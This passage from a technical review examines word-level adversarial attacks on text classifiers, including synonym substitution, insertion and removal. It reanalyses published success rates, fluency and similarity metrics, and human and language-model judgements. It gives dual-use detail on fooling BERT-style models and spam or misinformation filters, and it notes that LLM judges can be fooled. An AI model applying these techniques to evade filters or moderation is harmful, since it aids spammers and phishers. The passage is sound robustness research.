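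where δ is the set of words that are frequent in one class and rare in the other. If "disturbing" were common in negative reviews generally but in positive reviews of horror films, the attack could add it to a positive horror review. A reader who knows the genre might take it as praise, while the classifier would count it as criticism. But the frequencies alone cannot establish that the new word expresses praise in this particular sentence.

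The attack chooses the candidate with the lowest contribution to the current label. This word has the highest one-hot slope, so using HotFlip's first-order estimate on the same list would give the same choice.

### The order of edits

Starting with the word that has the highest contribution score, the attack works as follows:

1. If the word is an adverb and its score is "considerably high", remove it.
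2. Otherwise, select the candidate with the lowest contribution score.
3. If the original word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate before the original.
4. In all other cases, replace the original with the candidate. A genre word must be the same part of speech as the original. If it isn't, take the next best candidate.
5. Run the classifier. If the label hasn't changed, continue with the next word.

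The paper does not define "considerably high". Removal comes first because a sentence usually remains grammatical without an adverb. However, the rule as stated makes no exception for the adverb "never", and removing that word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The insertion rule probably applies less often. Synonyms of an adjective are normally adjectives too, so an adverb has to enter the list as a genre word or a typo. Samanta and Mehta's example changes "The movie was fair" to "The movie was extremely fair", which they read as a negative judgement. If the classifier gives little weight to "extremely", its label stays the same while the reader's changes. That would still be a mistake by the classifier, but it is the reverse of the usual attack, which is meant to change the classifier's label and keep the reader's.

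Samanta and Mehta knew that turning an arbitrary vector into a word is difficult, and their method avoids doing so. It takes every new word from a list and uses the gradient only to rank the options. Their attack therefore provides no evidence about rounding.

### Results on reviews and tweets

The first experiment used IMDB reviews of action films, comedies and dramas. The stated 45,000 reviews each for training and testing can't be right, since the whole collection contains 50,000. The comparison attack, TextFool, follows the method of Liang and colleagues. The similarity score compares each converted text with its original and is 1 when the two are identical.

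| | TextFool | Without genre words | With genre words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack | 74.53% | 74.53% | 74.53% |
| Accuracy after attack | 74.13% | 57.31% | 32.55% |
| Reviews converted | 0.64% | 42.76% | 90.64% |
| Average similarity | – | 0.9732 | 0.9164 |

Genre words more than doubled the share of reviews the attack could convert. They also made the new texts less similar to the originals.

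At first sight, an accuracy of 32.55% doesn't fit with a conversion rate of 90.64%. However, the attack also changes labels that were wrong, and with two classes this makes them right. If the attack had converted correct and incorrect predictions equally often, accuracy would have been

74.53% × 0.0936 + 25.47% × 0.9064 ≈ 30.1%

which is close to the reported figure. The two published numbers also make it possible to calculate the success rate on correctly classified reviews, provided that every converted review changed its label. It was about 89% with genre words and 40% without them. The success rates on reviews that the classifier had got wrong were higher, at about 96% and 50%, perhaps because these predictions were less confident to begin with.

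The second experiment used a classifier that predicts from a tweet and a profile description whether the author is a man or a woman. The attack converted 58.53% of the texts and lowered accuracy from 63.43% to 50.10%. The classifier was poor even before the attack, since guessing would be right about half the time if the two classes were equally common. The test also has no true label in the usual sense, because the author's gender stays the same however the attacker edits the text, and a reader may be unable to tell it from the words.

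TextFool's near-total failure does not show that the method of Liang and colleagues is ineffective. Samanta and Mehta wrote their own version and acknowledge that it may not match the original, because they found the description of its heuristics unclear. Their version is a different attack because it is automatic and mostly uses synonyms and typos. In the original, people searched for suitable facts and spent about 15 minutes on each text.

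### "Whiner" and "an 2 hours"

The published examples contain all three edits. In a favourable review of a vampire film, the attack changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner". A spellchecker would accept "whiner" because it is a real word, but it turns the reviewer's clearest praise into an insult. Most readers would probably recognise it as a typo because the rest of the review is enthusiastic. The attack also replaced "vicious" with "horrible" in a description of the vampires, which leaves the reviewer's opinion intact.

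In the same review, the attack removed "interesting" from "made for an interesting 2 hours", leaving the ungrammatical "an 2 hours". Under the stated rule, which was supposed to protect grammar, the attack should remove only adverbs, but "interesting" is an adjective. The program may have mislabelled the word's part of speech, or the code may not have followed the published algorithm.

The insertion in a negative review worked better. The original complained that a film's stories "are never elevated into a meaningful whole", and the attack changed the last words to "a greatly meaningful whole". The phrase is awkward but grammatical, and the sentence is still a complaint. In the same review, "plotless comedy" became "plotless funny", which replaces a noun with an adjective. The algorithm allows this because it checks the part of speech only for genre words. A similar substitution turned a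 tweet's "charger broke" into "charger damage". (TextFool's version of the negative review deleted "never", so the stories were now "elevated into a false meaningful whole".)

Samanta and Mehta did not report separate results for removal, insertion and substitution, so it is impossible to tell how much each edit contributed to the 90.64%. But the difference between the two versions of the attack shows that the candidate list mattered a great deal.

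### Random edits with an acceptance test

Later attacks mixed the three edits without a fixed order. The Metropolis-Hastings attack (MHA), by Zhang and colleagues, proposes an edit and then decides at random whether to keep it. The probability of keeping it is

α = min(1, π(x′)q(x | x′) / (π(x)q(x′ | x)))

Here x is the current text and x′ is the edited one. The score π is the text's probability under a language model multiplied by the classifier's probability for the wrong label. q(x′ | x) is the probability that the attack proposes this edit, and q(x | x′) is the probability that it proposes the reverse. The attack can occasionally accept a text with a lower score, which helps it escape an unproductive series of edits.

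This formula makes insertion and removal depend on each other. The reverse of an insertion is a removal, so if the attack could never propose removals, q(x | x′) would be zero and the attack would reject every insertion. With both edits, the attack can in principle reach any text from any other. *CGMH* proves this for its own sentence generator, which could delete every word of the first sentence and then insert every word of the second. This lets the attack search more texts, but it does not preserve the original meaning.

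On IMDB, MHA was not allowed to edit sentiment words or negations. The black-box version, which used substitution, insertion and removal, succeeded on 98.7% of reviews with an average of 1,372 queries. A second version used gradients to help select candidates, but it was limited to substitution because gradients for insertion and removal are hard to compute. It succeeded on 99.9% with 748 queries, so gradients helped more on this task than the two additional edits did.

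*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, an attack that makes all its edits with a masked language model. CLARE can replace a word with a gap, insert a gap between two words, or merge two words into one gap, and the language model then fills the gap. Insertion can change "I recommend" to "I highly recommend". Merging can remove a word, as when the model fills the gap left by "New York" with "York". CLARE finds the best of the three edits at each position and applies the most damaging ones first, with at most one edit per position.

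Against BERT on news articles, CLARE succeeded 79.1% of the time and changed 6.1% of the words. BERT-Attack, which only substitutes words, succeeded 63.4% of the time and changed 7.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider choice of edits. But CLARE also fills its gaps with a different language model and takes the new word into account when it chooses where to edit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of insertion and merging.

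### Fraud's Bargain Attack

Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, varied the mix of edits directly. They wrote that no earlier work had combined substitution, insertion and removal, although Liang's team, Samanta and Mehta, and the inventors of MHA had all done so. Their attack (FBA) repeats these steps:

1. Draw an edit at random. The recommended probabilities are 60% for substitution and 20% each for insertion and removal.
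2. Draw a position. The attack deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's raw score for the correct class falls. Words with a larger fall are more likely to be chosen.
3. For an insertion, put a gap to the left of the position and let a masked language model suggest words. For a substitution, also consider the nearest neighbours of the original word.
4. Accept or reject the edit with the same formula as MHA, using a score that rewards mistakes by the classifier and similarity to the original text.

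The reward for fooling the classifier stops growing once the probability of the correct class falls to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. After that, the attack can improve its score only by making the text more similar to the original. When it finishes, it returns the text that fooled the classifier with the fewest changes.

Ni and colleagues tested six mixes of substitution, insertion and removal on news articles, always giving insertion and removal the same probability. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than a quarter of the words and kept a similarity score above 0.5.

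| Substitution | Insertion and removal, each | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 69.12% | 16.3% | 231 |
| 20% | 40% | 78.10% | 15.3% | 201 |
| 40% | 30% | 94.12% | 15.1% | 179 |
| 60% | 20% | 93.12% | 10.3% | 133 |
| 80% | 10% | 91.12% | 12.3% | 112 |
| 100% | 0% | 87.01% | 14.3% | 110 |

Adding some insertions and removals to a substitution attack raised its success rate by about six percentage points, and the recommended mix also required fewer changes. Using only insertions and removals made the attack much weaker. The texts also became less natural as the share of substitutions fell, as measured by their rising perplexity.

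However, the table is weaker evidence about removal than the equal probabilities suggest. When the attack draws a removal, it goes ahead with probability 1/k, where k is the number of words on its shortlist for the other edits. Ni and colleagues do this to make any single removal about as likely as any single insertion, since there is only one way to remove a given word but many ways to insert one. If k were 20, the recommended mix would propose a real removal only 1% of the time. The experiment therefore mostly compares substitution with insertion.

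The acceptance test mattered far more than the mix of edits. Without the test, the random edits succeeded on only 25.19% of the same articles. Against the same classifier, PWWS, an older attack that only substitutes synonyms, succeeded on 85.31%, slightly less than FBA with substitution alone. PWWS was much faster on short texts labelled by emotion, taking 0.7 seconds per text compared with 120 for FBA. *Semantic Stealth*, a student project by Dey, Debnath and colleagues (2024), concluded that PWWS was both the stronger and the faster attack on BERT. This is weak evidence against the more extensive experiments by Ni's team, but it suggests that the advantage of mixing edits may depend on the setup.

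### Recent comparisons of edits

Hotoğlu and colleagues compared deletion with other word edits on emails from the Enron collection. They selected 3% of the words, using a score that comes from running a filter on each word by itself. They then deleted these words, replaced them with a token that stands for an unknown word, or replaced them with synonyms. The table gives the accuracy of the six filters:

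| Filter | No attack | Unknown token | Deletion | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 55.4% | 65.4% | 96.3% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 97.4% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 97.1% |
| Separate weights per position | 98.4% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 96.8% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 96.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 55.4% | 81.3% | 93.8% |

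Hotoğlu and colleagues conclude that replacing a word with an unknown token disrupts a filter more than deleting the word. This was true in 15 of the 18 comparisons across their three ways of selecting words, but not for the convolutional network in this table. Deleting a word joins its neighbours, which may have affected that network more than a marked gap would, as in the "not very good" example. But with the other two ways of selecting words, the unknown token disrupted the convolutional network more than deletion did, so this explanation is uncertain.

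Many of the selected words had no synonym, so the attack left them unchanged. The small effect of synonyms therefore doesn't show that substitution is a weak edit. Deletion also has an unfair advantage if the attack must preserve the email's message, because an email without its most spam-like words may no longer advertise anything.

*T2VAttack* (2025) compares edits to the prompts of text-to-video models. Deleting or substituting a word substantially reduced the match between video and prompt only when the word was important. The paper uses substitution and insertion for its main attacks but not deletion, because a missing word is more noticeable, especially an important one.

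## What the edits do to fluency and meaning

A success rate measures how often an attack changes a model's label, not whether people can still read the text or whether the new label is wrong. Those two questions involve four separate properties, which papers often cover with a single word such as "similar" or "imperceptible". An altered text is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, and natural if readers don't suspect that a program has altered it. It has the same meaning if it still communicates what the original did, and the same true label if a competent reader would still put it in the same class.

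Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, draw similar distinctions. The table combines some of their examples with changes from earlier sections:

| Change | Task | Grammatical | Natural | Same meaning | Same true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a good film" → "a bad film" | Sentiment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "can't compare" → "can't compares" | Sentiment | No | No | Yes | Yes |
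| "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" | Sentiment | Yes | No | Roughly | Yes |
| "Wednesday" → "Thursday" in a news report | Topic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "why" → "wherefore" | Modern or Early Modern English | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only the last column shows whether the model has made a mistake. When "good" becomes "bad", a new negative label is correct, as it was for "awful" in the toy review. Zhang and colleagues' survey calls the correct label the "should-be" output. An attack must leave it unchanged, but they note that few of the attacks they reviewed took it into account. Other definitions are stricter. For example, *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which uses language models to write adversarial texts, counts a text as adversarial only if it keeps the original meaning.

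Most published success rates compare the model's new label with the true label of the original text. If an attack changes the model's label for 90% of texts, but only 70% of those altered texts keep their true label, the real success rate is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. Finding the 70% figure requires human readers. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that human evaluation is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic measures instead.

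### Perplexity, parts of speech and grammar checkers

Perplexity is a common measure of fluency. For a text of n words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to word i. Because the formula averages over the whole text, one bad word has little effect on a long one. Suppose a replacement is 100 times less probable than the original word and the other probabilities stay the same. Perplexity then rises by a factor of 100^(1/n), which is an increase of 26% for a 20-word text but only 2.3% for a 200-word text.

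An edited text can be fluent but have the wrong meaning. Changing "good film" to "bad film" hardly affects perplexity, because "bad" is a common word before "film", whereas replacing "good" with a rare but accurate synonym raises it.

Scores for coherence between sentences can be just as hard to interpret. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on search systems that adds sentences to documents, measures coherence with a model that predicts whether one sentence follows another. On one collection, natural documents scored 0.82 and attacked documents 0.81. Either the added sentences fit well or the score is too insensitive to show that they don't.

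Many attacks require a new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. This rules out changing "plotless comedy" to "plotless funny", but it still allows changes in meaning, such as replacing "good" with "bad" or "winner" with "whiner". It also doesn't guarantee correct grammar, because "compare" and "compares" are both verbs. TextFooler, a widely used attack from 2019 that is unrelated to TextFool, even allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

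Morris and his co-authors used LanguageTool, a grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules, to check texts from TextFooler and from GeneticAttack, which recombines altered texts. In 38% of cases, the altered text had more errors than the original. The rate was 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack, although GeneticAttack uses perplexity to filter out ungrammatical words. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, the number of plural nouns after "a" rose from 20 to 294, and the number of wrong verb forms after words such as "can't" rose from 25 to 328.

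The true rate may be higher, because LanguageTool misses many errors. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had detected no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool then detected an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

Replacing single words seems to damage grammar even when a person chooses the replacements. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human substitutions increased the number of errors in 34.7% of reviews, while automatic attacks did so in 22.4% to 56.5%, depending on the attack.

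### Why opposites have similar vectors

Opposites such as "better" and "worst" can be close neighbours because the usual training methods give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. People write "an expensive hotel" and "an inexpensive hotel" in nearly the same sentences. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, introduced a way to separate such pairs after training. These are the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe before and after their correction:

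| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting starts with finished vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It defines the distance d between two words as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and moves the vectors to minimise the sum of three costs:

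- For each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d). A pair with a cosine of 0.7 costs 0.7, and the cost reaches zero when the vectors are at a right angle.
- For each pair of synonyms, d. This cost reaches zero only when the vectors point in the same direction.
- For each pair of words that were close neighbours originally, max(0, d − original distance). This discourages the method from separating words that are on neither list.

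Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The calculation took less than two minutes on a laptop. They tested the result on SimLex-999, which contains 999 word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a set of vectors already trained using paraphrases. By comparison, the average correlation between an individual rater and the overall human ranking was 0.78.

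Adding only the antonyms from WordNet, a database of word senses and their synonyms, raised GloVe's score to 0.52, while adding only synonyms raised it to 0.46. The method also separated some overly close pairs that were on neither list, such as "happiness" and "luck". But "bride" and "groom" remained too similar, as did "dinner" and "breakfast".

*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a later method that adjusts each pair relative to other words instead of in isolation. Attacks have mostly kept using the older vectors, including PivotAttack in 2026.

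### How many replacements are synonyms

Counter-fitted vectors solve the problem of antonyms better than the problem of words with several senses. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity in these vectors separates valid synonyms from other kinds of replacement. They counted a synonym as valid only if WordNet listed it for the sense in which the original text used the word. On their scale, a perfect test scores 1 and a random one 0.5:

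| Valid synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The last score is below 0.5 because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A stricter similarity limit therefore makes the attack more likely to change a word's form, which is often ungrammatical.

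The lists from which attacks choose their words contain few valid synonyms to begin with. Chiang and Lee examined the top 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles. They compared counter-fitted neighbours with two ways of getting suggestions from BERT, one that hides the original word and one that leaves it visible:

| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
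|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Everything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Candidates taken directly from WordNet can still change the meaning if the attack ignores word senses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is an acceptable replacement for "recommend", but "urge" belongs to another sense of the word. PWWS, which uses WordNet, replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT news classifier. Of the new words, 20.2% matched the original sense and 75.4% belonged to another one. In a report about a poisoned politician, "analyzed his blood" became "analyzed his lineage", which relies on the wrong sense of "blood".

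These percentages probably make the attacks look somewhat worse than they are. The program that identified word senses could make mistakes, and a word that WordNet does not list as a synonym may still fit. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the large "everything else" group, but many of the substitutions in it are clearly wrong. TextFooler moved a medical story from Singapore to Malaysia and changed the company name "Federal Mogul" to "Canada Mogul".

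### Why sentence similarity misses a changed word

Attacks also compare whole texts, usually by turning each one into a single vector and taking the cosine between the two. The simplest such vector is the average of the text's word vectors. If n word vectors have the average m and an attacker changes one of them by d, the new average is m + d/n. Changing one word therefore matters less in a longer text, as with Word Mover's Distance.

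Suppose the average is (1, 1), the toy model's vector for "good", and an attacker replaces one "good" with "awful". The change is d = (−3.0, 0.5). In a ten-word text, the average moves to (0.7, 1.05), and its cosine with the old average is

(0.7 + 1.05) / (√2 × √(0.7² + 1.05²)) ≈ 0.981

| Words in the text | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.141 |
| 10 | 0.981 |
| 20 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.9998 |

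In long texts, doubling the length cuts the gap between the cosine and 1 to about a quarter. A faithful paraphrase can easily score lower than the ten-word text that now contains "awful". If the paraphrase replaced every word and moved the average from "good" to "decent", the cosine would be 0.973. An average also ignores word order, so "not bad but good" and "not good but bad" have a cosine of exactly 1.

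Many attacks measure similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a neural network trained to produce sentence vectors. Chiang and Lee tested it by replacing one to ten words in news texts. To limit the effect of length, they followed TextFooler and compared only a window of seven words on either side of a change. Replacing words with antonyms still gave almost the same similarity as replacing them with synonyms. With random frequent words, the average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Similarities were even higher for whole texts, as the calculation above suggests.

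The limit's effect also depends on which texts the attack compares. BAE, which takes its words from BERT, compares each new text with the version just before the latest replacement, so each step can be small enough to pass even if the final text is far from the original.

An attacker can also exploit the encoder deliberately. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) searches for antonym replacements that change a sentence's meaning while keeping the encoder's score for its similarity to the original as high as possible. An ordinary attack can do the same by accident, since it tries many candidates and keeps any that pass the similarity test.

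Researchers still rely on these scores. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses USE similarity to measure how well meaning is preserved. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses paraphrases to train a detector of AI-generated text and keeps only those with a similarity of at least 0.85, because lower limits let through changes in meaning. That limit may suit paraphrases, which change many words, but it is probably too loose for an attack that changes only one.

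### Stricter limits and lower success rates

Morris and colleagues based their limits on human judgements. They first used Amazon's Mechanical Turk to collect ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks per method and dataset. Workers saw the original and altered texts and rated whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. Some earlier studies had asked whether the texts were "similar", but Morris's team avoided this question because people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words.

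The team then looked for limits at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived. They raised TextFooler's minimum cosine between words from 0.5 to 0.9, set a minimum of 0.98 between sentences, and rejected any text in which LanguageTool found new errors. This table compares the original attack on BERT with the adjusted one:

| Texts | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, adjusted | Success, original | Success, adjusted |
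|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Attack success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on short film reviews would have been 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check. This is consistent with HotFlip's 2% success rate under strict limits on whole words, and with the weaker attacks that Michel and colleagues got from lists of nearby words.

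The adjusted texts were also harder to recognise as altered. Workers distinguished original from altered reviews with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2% before the adjustment. Guessing would give 50%. In one of the better examples, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" changed BERT's label.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Morris and colleagues' claim that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Cosine similarity is poor at identifying valid synonyms, so the strict similarity limits must also reject some good replacements, and some of the attacks that still succeed aren't valid. Chiang and Lee found that many of the adjusted attack's changes are wrong verb forms, which the similarity limit favours and LanguageTool misses. The reported error rate of zero after the adjustment means only that LanguageTool found no new errors.

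The experiments also showed that loose limits can make a search method look better than it is. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack, but under identical limits GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones), though it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

### What readers notice

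In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge text altered by nine attacks. Most earlier attack papers used fewer than ten readers or none. The altered texts were film and service reviews of at most 50 words that had all fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each participant first read five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals. For each review, they labelled the sentiment, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether they thought a computer had changed the text. Later they saw four altered reviews beside their originals.

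| Attack | Correct sentiment label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
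| All attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. Part of this is ordinary disagreement, since readers also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. If they make such mistakes equally often on altered texts, and the attacks reversed the true label of a share q, then

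0.8878(1 − q) + 0.1122q = 0.7186

which gives q ≈ 0.22. So the attacks probably reversed about a fifth of the labels, or made a larger share of the texts too ambiguous to judge.

The three attacks that take their words from masked language models (BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack) preserved the label less often than the two that use counter-fitted vectors (TextFooler and FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack). This fits the candidate lists, in which BERT's suggestions contained fewer synonyms and some antonyms.

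TextFooler also shows how much the success rate depends on what the edited text must preserve. In Morris's experiments, it succeeded on 86.6% of short film reviews. If 85.9% of those edited reviews kept their true label, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, its success rate would be about 74% counting only those. When Morris's team also required the edits to preserve meaning, the rate fell to 10.6%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and texts, but a review can clearly lose much of its meaning and still sound positive.

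Readers who suspected a text identified 45.28% of the changed words. More changes made a text more suspicious and less clear, but didn't affect how often readers chose the right label.

The results on grammar are harder to interpret. When participants saw an altered text by itself, they apparently found errors most often in CLARE's texts and least often in BERT-Attack's. When they compared it with the original, the order reversed, and they found new errors in 16.4% of CLARE's texts and 55.4% of BERT-Attack's. They apparently suspected texts with errors less often than texts without them (44.6% against 73.0%). The question was whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If "yes" answers were counted as errors, that would explain both the reversal and the lower suspicion of texts with errors. The paper's conclusion that errors don't make a text suspicious is therefore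 doubtful.

People may notice fewer of the edits in longer texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), readers with experience of academic writing looked for attacks in research papers. They found synonym replacements hard to detect even though they knew some papers contained changes.

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams attacked classifiers that detect misinformation. The human evaluation used 100 successful attacks from each team on a fact-checking task, where small details matter. Two people judged whether each altered text kept the original meaning, changed it or made no sense, and a third settled disagreements.

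One entry was BeamAttack, which replaces words with a language model's suggestions or deletes them. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* that it fooled the classifiers in 97% of cases overall. On the fact-checking task, its texts averaged 0.84 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to the originals that here ranges from 0 to 1. But the human judges found that only 7% preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In one case, BeamAttack replaced "together" with "pants" in the sentence "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together".

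The test was strict, because changing a name or a year counted as changing the meaning. Nearly all of BeamAttack's judged texts also came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist them, and fooling such a classifier usually takes larger changes. Still, the automatic scores did not predict the human judgements well. Another team, which replaced letters with similar-looking characters, finished last in the automatic ranking but did well with the human judges.

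### Language models as judges and writers

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of human readers to check both the labels and the fluency of the altered texts. It assigned the original topic to 87.4% of the news articles altered by LBA, close to the 89.4% for unaltered articles, but rated only 15.5% of the altered articles as fluent. For short film reviews, it rated 38.0% of the altered texts as fluent, although a smaller share kept their label.

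The results also depend on the rater's instructions. *SentAttack* prompted a language model to rate fluency and ignore meaning, so a high rating is no evidence that the text kept its meaning.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested its two language-model judges by planting known errors in texts that both had accepted. Changed occupations and garbled word order got past both judges in at most 10% of cases. Changes in the strength of an opinion were harder to detect. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58–68% of them on its own, but at most 18% got past both. When the judges saw the same accepted texts again in a different order, they accepted only 86–94% of them.

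A judge may also be vulnerable to the attacks it evaluates. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten models as judges and found no model family robust to every attack. In one example, a tiny change to a text raised its score from 9.3 to 10.0. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language models with human judges in deciding whether a chatbot's answers were harmful. On material from attacks, the models' accuracy could fall almost to chance. Comparing two versions of a review is a different task, but the same problem could affect Guo's results. If a text that fooled BERT also fools GPT-4o, GPT-4o will report that the label changed when a person would not.

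*Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a language model to generate whole sentences instead of replacing individual words. Four people compared 50 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two collections. The paper reports that the altered texts preserved the meaning well and sounded more natural. Generating whole sentences avoids many of the agreement and word-form errors that replacements cause, but a change in meaning can be harder to notice in a fluent sentence than in a clumsy one.

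### Damage by type of edit

Substitution, removal and insertion tend to damage a text in different ways:

| Edit | Typical damage to grammar | Typical damage to meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Wrong word form, as in "can't compares" | Wrong sense or opposite, as when "blood" becomes "lineage" |
| Removal | Broken phrase, as in "an 2 hours" | Lost negation, as when "never elevated" becomes "elevated" |
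| Insertion | Often little, if the new word fits | New claim or stronger emphasis, as in "greatly meaningful" |

A substitution can also remove a negation. TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. The edit made the criticism ambiguous, so it's unclear whether the new label is wrong. Changing "4/10" to "7/10" keeps the text grammatical but reverses the verdict.

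Automatic measures often miss a lost negation. Deleting a word with vector v from a text of n words with average vector m changes the average by (m − v)/(n − 1). This change is small in a long text and zero if v equals m, however important the word was. Perplexity may not help either, because "are elevated into a meaningful whole" reads normally without its negation. It is more likely to detect the ungrammatical "an 2 hours", which does less harm to the meaning.

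Insertion keeps all the original words, so readers can usually still recognise the subject, but it may add a false claim, as in Liang's encyclopedia entries. Adding "extremely" or "greatly" changes the strength of an opinion, a kind of change that gpt-oss-120b often missed.

There is little evidence on which edit does the most damage. Fazla and colleagues suspect that removal caused many of BeamAttack's nonsensical texts, but they didn't count those texts separately. Substitution clearly caused some, including a quotation from Voltaire in which the attack replaced several words with forms of "advertisement". Ni's comparison of edits probably included too few real removals to settle the question. Dyrmishi and colleagues designed their study for replacements. They included CLARE, which can also insert and merge words, but did not report those edits separately.

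### Texts that don't have to look natural

An attacker may not care whether a text looks natural. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that research on adversarial text confuses several purposes, including security, model evaluation and data augmentation. An unnoticeable change may be useful for studying how a model works, but a spammer only needs to get past the filter. Przybyła and colleagues point out that large platforms increasingly use classifiers to replace human moderators as well as to assist them. If a platform blocks a post, its author can change the wording and try again.

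Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, fake news and phishing messages still have to work on the people who receive them. They cite an attack that got a fake news story past a detector by changing names, but few readers would believe the altered story, which mentions a "Donald Hobo". They accept that human judgement is unnecessary for systems that neither involve nor affect people.

How much damage to the text an attacker can tolerate depends on the reader. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes an illegal copy of a book. The people who download it know someone has altered the file and don't mind, as long as they can read it. A phishing email that pretends to come from a bank has to look much more natural.

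For a spam filter, letting through an ungrammatical advertisement is still a mistake, unless the attack has removed the offer.

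## Training on perturbed vectors and training on real words

An attacker has to submit text, but developers control everything that enters their own model during training, so they can train it directly on perturbed vectors without turning them back into words. It is less clear whether this protects the model against people who edit real text, because the small perturbations used in training usually leave a vector closer to its original word than to any other.

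### Training without producing text

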